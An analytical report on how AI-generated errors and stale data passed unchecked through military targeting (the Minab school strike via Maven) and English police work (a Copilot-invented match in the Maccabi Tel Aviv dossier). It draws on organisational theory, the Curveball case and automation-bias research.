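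When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated target files on the country, and the critical information alone took more than a year. Before the attack on Iran, they again had thousands of files to update and ran out of time. According to Antena 3, they started with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and mostly finished them. Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that fixed sites had lower priority and remained largely unverified. When the bombing began, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

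### The last chances to stop the strike

CNN reported in July that the targeting system contained warnings. Three sources said that messages marked some Iranian records as years out of date and in need of fresh checks, and that a senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings the sources described applied to many targets, and it is less clear what the commanders saw about the school itself.

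The site also went through Maven, made by the software company Palantir. Maven now sits between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews in what the military calls the "kill chain", a sequence of steps that has traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The building entered Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

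Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the targeting system was already displaying warnings. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the target databases but not in Maven, or perhaps the commanders who overrode them were not the people who trusted Maven to check. The difference matters for prevention because a missing warning requires a software fix, while commanders who override warnings need different rules or more time.

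A commander can also order "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. Military doctrine makes this optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war. If the Minab site was among them, the vetting failed to reveal a school that was visible on a public map.

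The Pentagon had set up civilian harm mitigation teams to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that this programme began in 2022 and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The teams' reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and officials from the inquiry said that nobody from the team reviewed Minab. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Bloomberg cautions that a review might not have raised doubts about the site. A specialist who relied on the same database would have seen the same wrong label, but mapping the surrounding civilian area should have given them a reason to look at newer images.

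### An unpublished inquiry

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. However, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that, within a week, the military's own initial damage assessment also indicated that the US was responsible.

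Cooper ordered an investigation in March and chose an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. Centcom received the findings in April. By early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the broader review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. CNN's sources said that Centcom had restricted the findings to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official, however, said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

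The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. Both chambers of Congress were working on provisions to force their release. A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission.

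### Was the cause old data or reliance on AI?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for what goes into Maven, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. Former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up with them.

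Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, believes nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also called targeting a "moribund" career field, which had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg agree that the data was old, but they also list overreliance on AI and the compressed schedule among the causes. By their account, the later steps of the kill chain should have caught a bad record, but staff did less at those steps because they were rushed and expected Maven to do some of the checking. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

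The evidence about old data is much stronger than the evidence about reliance on AI. Anyone can confirm from commercial satellite images that the site had changed, and CNN and Bloomberg reported that the target record had not. The evidence about reliance on AI comes from anonymous officials, whose descriptions don't indicate how many people trusted Maven to find errors or which checks they skipped as a result. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school.

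Old data explains why the school was in the database as a target, but not why it stayed on the list until the launch. Haste explains that better than AI does, since commanders in a hurry could have ignored the same warnings on a printed list. More time would not necessarily have saved the school, because reviewers had already had seven years to correct the entry. Maven probably increased the number of old records the military could act on at once. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which enabled the US to hit more than 1,000 targets. A slower process might have left a low-priority building in Minab for a later day, when analysts could have reviewed its file.

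After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check some staff had expected was technically possible and that Maven had not been performing it, at least in this form, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault. Centcom has also tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

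### Why the check worked for the ship and not for the school

The new claim about the ship came from a chatbot's answer to an analyst's query. The intelligence on the manifest existed before that answer, so officials could compare the two and see that they did not match. This kind of check exposes hallucinations, and it worked here, though very late.

The same check would have failed at Minab because the database was wrong. To find the error, someone had to consult a source outside the database, such as the analyst's 2019 remark, the December 2025 images or Google Maps. Those sources were available, but the process didn't require anyone to check them. The warnings about old records could have prompted a search, but commanders overrode them.

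The two decisions also received very different amounts of attention. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single operation that clearly risked conflict between two nuclear powers, so officials had a strong reason to reread the evidence. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day, and its label made it look like an ordinary naval building. Analysts had also prioritized record updates by how dangerous each target was to American forces, so a fixed building that could not threaten anyone came late, regardless of how many children were inside.

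## What happened when police and emergency services relied on AI-made falsehoods?

Two English cases show what AI-made falsehoods can do outside the armed forces. In Birmingham, a police document defending a ban on visiting fans cited a football match that never took place. In Lancaster, a fake picture of a broken bridge stopped trains at night. Outsiders know far more about the Birmingham case than about either of the Iran war cases, because officials had to answer questions in public and two inquiries read the force's internal records.

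### The invented match

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters in the ground. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament that the city council made this decision on the advice of its safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies that discusses safety at events. The group acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police.

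According to a letter to MPs from the chief constable at the time, Guildford (2026), the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, on 5 September, two months before the match, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom. Copilot returned a false result, a match against West Ham United. The manager emailed it the same day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, who noted it in the plan for the operation. On 17 September the manager also told the first meeting of the gold group, which sets strategy, about it. A dossier for the safety advisory group, dated 23 October, then repeated it and gave the date of the West Ham match as 9 November 2023.

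West Ham did play that evening, but against Olympiacos of Greece. Anyone could have checked this against a list of results in a minute, but nobody did in the nearly seven weeks during which the error passed through an email, a plan, a meeting and a dossier.

The force had already received more useful information from its usual source, the national football intelligence system. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the system had no record of Maccabi in Britain. The club had played there, but nobody had reported any incidents. One MP, Paul Kohler, suggested that the lack of incidents was itself an answer, in the session published as the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). It was modest evidence that earlier visits had gone well, but the search for a fixture to fill the gap obscured it.

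At a UK Parliament hearing on 1 December, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, pointed out another missed check. If Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, the obvious step was to ask London's Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. Asking would have exposed the error, and might also have led the force to a real match against Chelsea, which Mann had attended along with about 3,000 Maccabi supporters. Guildford confirmed that the force had not asked the Metropolitan Police about that match, and said it relied on the national football policing unit for such information.

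### Did it cause the ban?

The invented match almost certainly did not cause the ban. The safety advisory group made its decision on 16 October after spoken briefings. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reviewed the recordings as chief inspector of constabulary and found no mention of the errors that appeared only in the later dossier, including the match. The force was still planning to admit Maccabi fans when it first recorded the match. It changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

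The false match may still have had some influence. Cooke pointed out that the commanders already had the inaccurate material in mind when they recommended the ban. The group also met again on 24 October, after the prime minister publicly called the decision wrong, and its chair promised to reconsider the decision from scratch based on the dossier. The false match therefore reached the group after the original decision, in time to help defend it. This may be why the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the dossier "underpinned" the ban, although the ban came first.

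The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The gold commander sent the group's chair a letter containing some AI-sourced information on 10 October, six days before the decision. The Amsterdam claims are more serious than the West Ham item because the events there were the main reason for the ban.

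The MPs did not specify which claims came from Copilot, and it may no longer be possible to identify them all. Guildford said several of the disputed claims came from the call with the Dutch commanders, who deny much of what the force attributed to them. Nobody recorded the call. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, typed them into an email eight days later and threw the originals away. If a claim appears in both the email and a Copilot answer, there is no earlier record to show whether it came from a Dutch commander, a misunderstanding or Copilot.

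### The other errors in the dossier

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the dossier, and the West Ham match was the only one that did not concern Amsterdam.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence for the figure; Dutch commanders gave 1,200 |
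| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
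| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions an assault on one driver; others attacked vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Human mistakes, rather than AI, can explain at least some of these errors. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about the whole operation. The Dutch commanders remembered mentioning 5,000 officers, but in connection with a match in Paris. Mann thought the figure of 500 to 600 fans combined a group of 50 to 70 involved in the trouble with about 400 others who were in a casino while a crowd waited outside to ambush them, which would mean the force counted potential victims as attackers.

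All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. Careless mistakes would probably have made some of it look better. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, favouring information that fitted its expectations, but found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent. The force also held official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims.

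The West Ham claim was fairly harmless by comparison. The sentence in the dossier mentioned no trouble at the match, and a quiet visit to London would, if anything, have been a reason to let the fans in. Guildford told MPs that the error had "no material impact" on the document. That is defensible for the sentence alone, but the error was the clearest sign that nobody had checked the document properly, because anyone could have looked up a football result, while a reader in Birmingham could not easily establish what happened beside an Amsterdam canal.

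Some accounts give the chatbot too much of the blame. The headline of PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament after admitting a major and controversial policy decision* attributed the ban to AI "making stuff up". Thorne writes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that Copilot referred to disorder at the invented match, but the dossier's sentence does not mention disorder.

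The force's own procedure might not have caught the West Ham error either. Some of the dossier's contents had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the dossier. Cooke criticised both failings. A proper review might well have corrected the claims about Amsterdam, but the intelligence manager had introduced the West Ham match, so a reviewer could easily have accepted it as a specialist's work.

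The safety advisory group did little to make up for this. Its chair sensibly asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October, but the reply contained more inaccurate claims. The MPs concluded that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to request further justification afterwards. They thought this gave the police a chance to strengthen their case.

### How the force's story changed

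Over six weeks, Guildford gave MPs three different explanations for the match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping", meaning a search through posts. When Kohler asked if somebody had simply done an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told the committee, "We do not use AI", and said one officer had found the match through a Google search. Asked whether this meant Google's AI function, he replied only that it had been a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had become gold commander after the ban, also said AI had not been used.

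On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to apologise, saying that the news about Copilot had reached the chief constable's office only the previous Friday. A second letter, three days later, gave the dates and explained that a football officer had run one search on Google and the intelligence manager another on Copilot. In the meantime Cooke had published the account of another interviewee from the force, who called the match "an AI hallucination".

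The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. It found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, that staff did not at first tell the senior officers about it, and that people in the force knew about it by the January hearing. It also criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked directly about AI five weeks earlier. Guildford retired within days of the second letter.

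The force took four months from the search to establish where its own claim had come from, and did so only under pressure from two inquiries, long after the match was over. A chief constable relies on briefings passed up a chain, and Guildford's denials repeated unchecked claims from people below him.

In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigators have made no findings. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

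A more troubling police case may involve deliberate falsehood. Thorne describes a criminal investigation into allegations that a Derbyshire detective told a chatbot to write case paperwork to influence charging decisions. There have been no charges, but several rape convictions are under review. If the allegations are true, training staff to spot hallucinations would not have helped, because the detective wanted the slanted text.

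### The bridge at Lancaster

Shortly after a small earthquake shook north-west England in December 2025, a picture appeared online, seeming to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. BBC News reported that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of the picture at about half past midnight and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. The bridge was intact, and the line fully reopened at about two in the morning. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains. The BBC described the picture as a suspected AI fake, partly because a chatbot had pointed to signs of manipulation, which is fairly weak evidence.

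Stopping the trains was reasonable even though the picture was false. The earthquake was real, so damage was possible, and the controllers could not rule it out from their desks. Stopping trains unnecessarily would also do far less harm than letting one run onto a broken bridge. If, for illustration, the delays cost £100,000 and a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £100 million in deaths, injuries and damage, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of real damage was above one in a thousand. Small earthquakes seldom break bridges, but few controllers who had just seen that picture would have been confident that the risk was below that.

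The hoax caused about 90 minutes of disruption at a quiet time of night and made work for the inspection team. At eight in the morning, the same picture would have held up far more people. A hoaxer can also try again with almost no effort, and each false alarm gives controllers a reason to take the next picture less seriously, which could eventually be more dangerous than the delays.

Network Rail did well by the standard of noticing, tracing and correcting a falsehood before doing anything irreversible. It didn't need to identify the picture as a fake before acting, because it chose an action it could undo and then sent people to check.

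### What responders can check

Responders have much less time than intelligence staff to check what the public sends them. In October 2025, police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned about a prank in which young people sent their parents AI-made pictures of a homeless stranger inside the family home. Some parents called the police. A dispatcher who receives such a call can't spend long checking where the picture came from, so officers have to treat it as a burglary in progress and can confirm that there is no intruder only after they reach the house.

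Visiting the scene settles some questions much better than others. An inspector can see whether a bridge is standing, but if someone posts a fake sighting of a missing child in a wood, searchers who find nobody there cannot conclude that the sighting was false, because the child may have walked on. They could spend hours in the wrong place, delaying the search of the right one.

The police in Birmingham were called responders but were working much more like an intelligence staff. They had two months to predict how a crowd would behave, and because nobody could observe that in advance, they had to rely on records of the past. Many of those records were public or a phone call away, so the force had both the time and the sources to check its information, whereas the railway controllers, at half past midnight, could check theirs only by sending someone to the bridge.

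## Why does a false report gain credibility as it passes from desk to desk?

A false report gains credibility because the people at each desk pass on a conclusion without most of its evidence, and those at the next desk are more inclined to believe it because colleagues passed it on. This can happen without anyone lying. In Birmingham, the invented football match began as one manager's search result and ended as a dated fixture in a police dossier, although nobody had learned anything new about it in between. Organisation theorists and economists had described much of what went wrong there long before chatbots were in common use.

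### Conclusions without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from evidence and passing on only the inferences. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) recounts March and Simon's example of someone turning completed questionnaires into a statistical table. A reader of the table can check that the columns add up and that the figures fit what other people have reported, but can't tell if half the respondents misunderstood question four. March and Simon concluded that such a reader has to rely mainly on confidence in the source and knowledge of its biases.

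Institutions have to summarize evidence, since no minister could read every intercept. But a summary can mislead when it leaves out the doubt along with the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 percent likely that some vehicles in a hazy image of a harbour are missile launchers. A colleague reads "launchers in the harbour" and thinks it 80 percent likely that they belong to a full air-defence battery. A planner reads "battery in the harbour" and thinks it 80 percent likely that the enemy means to defend the port. The planner will report 80 percent confidence, but the chance that all three steps hold is only about 51 percent.

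### Formats that make a guess look like a finding

An intelligence product has a serial number, a classification and fixed headings. These show that somebody followed a procedure, but readers easily take them as a sign that somebody verified the content. In the Chinese ship case, the analyst used AI a second time to put the chatbot's claim into this standard form, which made it look verified.

Standard vocabulary can also hide doubt. In 1951 the board responsible for US National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements, agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". When one member later asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, a disagreement they had not noticed when they agreed on the phrase.

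Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that when experts don't explain how strong their evidence is, decision-makers have to guess. Some experts keep quiet about their uncertainty because they feel that a number would convey more precision than they have. But a president may mobilise troops if they read "serious possibility" as 80 percent, and do nothing if they read it as 20 percent.

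### Several reports, one source

Circular reporting occurs when several reports look independent but come from one source. An informant may talk to two agencies, or an ally may paraphrase a report and send it back.

Suppose that 2 percent of ships of a certain kind, or 20 in 1,000, carry weapons parts, and that an agency receives a report of weapons parts for half of the ships that carry them and 5 percent of the ships that don't. A ship that carries weapons parts is then ten times as likely to be reported as one that doesn't. Out of 1,000 ships, the agency will receive reports on 10 of the 20 that carry weapons parts and 49 of the 980 that don't. Of the 59 reported ships, 10 carry weapons parts, so a single report raises the probability that a ship carries them from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

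Suppose two more reports arrive about the same ship, each as good as the original and independent of it. The probability that the claim is true is 67 percent with two reports and 95 percent with three. A commander who will board only if the claim is more likely true than false would hold back after one report but send the team once a second arrived.

If the later reports merely repeat the original, they would have arrived whether or not the ship was guilty. They therefore don't help distinguish the 10 guilty ships from the 49 innocent ones, and the probability should stay at 17 percent. A reader who mistakes them for independent reports will be 95 percent sure when the evidence supports only 17 percent. For the same reason, a hundred consistent reports from one person can't make a reader more sure of a claim than the reader is that this person would not invent it.

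Real cases often fall between these extremes. A second agency that interviews the same informant may catch a mistranslation or a lie, so its report adds some evidence. If each follow-up report were twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, instead of ten times as likely, the probability would rise to 29 percent after the first and 45 percent after the second. A reader must know where each report came from to choose between these figures, but agencies routinely leave that out to protect their sources.

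### Following the people ahead

Information can also get lost when everyone reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, analysed how people decide one after another when they can see what their predecessors did. An informational cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to copy the others, regardless of their own information.

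A line of officers might each judge in turn whether a report is credible. Each has some private evidence, which points the right way 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. An officer whose evidence exactly balances the earlier verdicts follows their own evidence. If the first two officers accept the report, the third should accept it too, even with contrary evidence, because two indications outweigh one. The fourth officer knows the third would have accepted it either way, so they face the same choice and also accept. Every later officer does the same.

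The first two officers are both wrong 9 percent of the time. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again with the next pair, and over a long line the officers settle on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. Adding more officers doesn't lower that rate. If 100 officers wrote down their verdicts independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. In their model, everyone understands that the consensus rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of new public evidence can overturn it. A consensus within an institution is probably harder to overturn. Someone who opens a file with six approvals can't tell that four of the officers were only following the other two, and will want strong evidence before contradicting all six.

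### Reviewers who assume that someone else checked

Suppose four reviewers read a report in turn, and each independently catches half of the errors that reach them. Of 100 errors, 50 get past the first reviewer, 25 past the second, about 12 past the third and about 6 past the last, so together the reviewers catch about 94.

Now suppose the last three reviewers trust the first and only skim, so that each catches 10 percent of the errors that reach them. The same 50 errors get past the first reviewer, 45 get past the second, about 40 get past the third, and about 36 get past the fourth. Two reviewers who did their own checking would have let through only 25. Adding a reviewer can therefore let more errors through if it leads the others to check less carefully.

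The 6 percent figure is also optimistic for diligent reviewers, because it is correct only if they miss different things, and they usually all read the same text. If half of the errors are invisible in that text, as when a summary is faithful to a forged file, those 50 will get past any number of careful readers. Only a reviewer who checks the original evidence or finds other evidence can reduce that number.

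### Corrections that do not travel as far

Other people copy a report into summaries, maps and briefings, and the author seldom knows about most of the copies. A correction normally goes to those who received the original. Someone who read only a summary may not get the correction, or may get it without recognising which sentence it affects. Suppose ten desks each used the harbour report in three products. If all ten receive the correction but only five amend their work, 15 of the 30 products remain wrong.

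People also have less reason to spread a correction than to spread the original report. A new report about a battery may change a plan and earn its author some credit, but withdrawing it embarrasses the author and everyone who relied on it.

### Curveball

The best-documented test of these ideas predates modern AI tools. In 1999 an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, whom US agencies codenamed Curveball, began telling German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the public documents on the case, including part of the 2005 report by the presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commission, which had access to secret files and interviewed many of those involved, found that Curveball was a fabricator and that his word was the central basis for the US judgement on Iraq's biological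 weapons.

Several people handled Curveball's account before any American analyst read it. Prados notes that Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans recorded what he said in German, and US officials translated it back into English. Although the Germans refused to let the Americans question him, the DIA's human intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

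The wording became firmer over time. In December 2000 analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated flatly that Iraq had biological weapons. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness.

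The estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", but nearly all the detail came from one man.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA formally withdrew them in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | The source took back the claim in October 2003, but nobody withdrew the report |
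| A defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group, had introduced | 1, in 2002 | The DIA declared the source a fabricator in May 2002 but left the report in circulation |
| A source passing on information from someone US agencies could not identify | 1 | It also proved problematic |

The four were different people, so this was not circular reporting in the strict sense, but readers made a similar mistake by counting several sources where the evidence was worth little more than one. True circular reporting occurred after the invasion. US forces found two trailers, which the CIA presented as probable mobile laboratories of the kind Curveball had described. Curveball looked at photographs and picked out components that he said resembled those in his earlier account. The trailers seemed to confirm his story, even though he was helping to confirm what they were. Investigators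 later concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

The commission suspected circular reporting on a larger scale between allies. Western services had shared a lot of intelligence on Iraq without identifying their sources, and the commission considered this one reason they had all seemed to agree.

Each group of reviewers left it to another to check whether Curveball was honest. Officials in the DIA's human intelligence service told investigators that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the source was up to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether the laboratories were technically plausible, and decided that they were. They apparently meant only this when they called Curveball "credible" in the estimate, but a policymaker would naturally have thought that somebody had established his honesty.

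Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, said that a German intelligence officer had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agency had plenty of other evidence. He did not know that Curveball was nearly all it had. His reasoning is typical of an informational cascade, in which people reasonably discount their own information because they believe that everyone else has more.

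His subordinate Margaret Henoch argued at a heated meeting in December that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst defended Curveball just as strongly. The next day, an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote a summary that played down Henoch's objections and listed reasons to believe the source. One was that US contractors had replicated the laboratory design and "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up; there were apparently only drawings.

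The commission found that criticism of Curveball grew milder when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy, so uncertainty absorption affected the warnings too. How far up the warnings got remains in dispute. CIA director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied having heard before the war that Curveball might be a fabricator, and Tenet said the German officer later denied calling Curveball one. Prados finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Powell apparently heard none of the warnings, although he had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

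In a reply to the commission, McLaughlin (2005) argued that the officers concerned should have turned the German warning into a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reporting, so that everyone would know there was a problem. The case of the defector from the Iraqi National Congress shows that a notice alone would not have been enough. The DIA issued one about him, but it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to the electronic copy, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his. Within two months they were using the report again, and it reached both the estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that vetted the speech but did not realise that one of the claims came from that defector.

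Withdrawing Curveball's own reports took much longer. In October 2003, CIA analysts in Iraq told the head of the weapons search that Curveball's story was "all false". Some colleagues and managers at headquarters still defended it, partly because they feared how a retraction would look to the agency's leaders and in Washington.

The report's passage from desk to desk explains why Powell and others far from the evidence did not know how thin it was, but not why the weapons analysts believed Curveball when they knew that nearly all of it came from him. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. The analysts speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The commission blamed the error chiefly on a strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, which made weak evidence look sufficient. It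 found no sign that political pressure had changed any judgement, though managers had rewarded work that fitted the consensus.

The error also spread to assessments of Iraq's chemical weapons. An analyst who worked on them told the commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. A reader who saw both assessments in the same estimate could easily have thought that each supported the other.

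### What AI changes

With AI, uncertainty absorption can begin before anyone has seen the evidence. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) expects machines to do more of the sorting of data, correlating of signals and proposing of explanations. A reader who doubts a report and calls the analyst may then find that the analyst hasn't looked at the evidence either.

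Hansen and Borch found something similar in finance, drawing on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people applying machine learning. The models reduced users' uncertainty about markets but created new uncertainty about how the models had reached their answers, which even specialists could not always explain. The parallel with intelligence work is imperfect because when a language model cites a document, anyone with access can open it, whereas a trading model provides no such document.

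Fluent prose removes another warning sign. When an analyst did not understand a subject, the draft used to have gaps and awkward phrasing that a supervisor might question. A language model can turn that analyst's thin notes into a smooth report in the standard format.

Volume and speed mainly affect review and correction. If a team that can properly review 40 reports a day receives 400, it must either skip most of them or skim them all, and skimming let through 36 errors in 100 instead of 6. Faster drafting also lets an error spread further before anybody notices it. Curveball's claims took more than two years to get from the first reports to the 2002 estimate, and people raised doubts several times during that period.

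The newest risk comes from many desks using one model. Suppose three analysts in different agencies examine the same ambiguous cargo manifest, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread it only once in 8,000 cases. If they all rely on a model that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, all three will be wrong once in 20 cases. The real gap would be smaller, because analysts with the same training share some mistakes and a model does not always answer the same question in the same way.

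Errors of this kind would also get past the usual check for circular reporting. An officer who checks whether three reports share an informant will find three authors, and perhaps three different documents, with only the software in common. To notice the connection, the officer would need a record of which model each author used and for what. This danger follows from how the tools work, but nobody has yet published a count of how often it has happened in intelligence reporting. AI agents that read one another's output could form cascades in much the same way.

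AI does not change why people leave out evidence, defer to colleagues or delay withdrawing a report. Agencies will still hide their sources from one another, and managers will still dislike admitting a mistake to their superiors. Some AI errors may be easier to correct than a human fabrication. Officials in the ship case could reread the intelligence behind the chatbot's claim before anyone boarded, whereas the CIA could not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

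## When do people believe a wrong machine, and when do they reject a right one?

People are most likely to believe a machine's wrong answer when they doubt their own ability or can't check the answer, and to reject a right one when they can see the scene for themselves or when a mistake could kill civilians. The same person often makes both errors in one sitting.

Psychologists call the first error automation bias and the second algorithm aversion, and both have cost lives. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to faults in the automated system that identifies aircraft and partly to a habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified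 it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### How experiments separate the two errors

In a typical experiment, the subject looks at some evidence and gives an answer, then receives advice and may answer again. The researchers decide in advance whether the advice will be right. A subject who drops a right answer for wrong advice has relied on the adviser too much, and one who keeps a wrong answer after right advice has relied on it too little.

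The researchers test whether the machine itself matters by giving other subjects the same advice in the name of a human analyst. Suppose 40 people in 100 reject correct advice from an algorithm. If 40 in 100 also reject it from an analyst, they are resisting advice whatever its source. If only 20 do, the 20-point difference is algorithm aversion.

This design can't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some of the staff who expected Maven to flag stale records may have made this kind of error.

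### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They had to say whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification.

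After giving their first answer, most subjects received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and randomly chose whether its answer was right or wrong. In some rounds, subjects received no advice.

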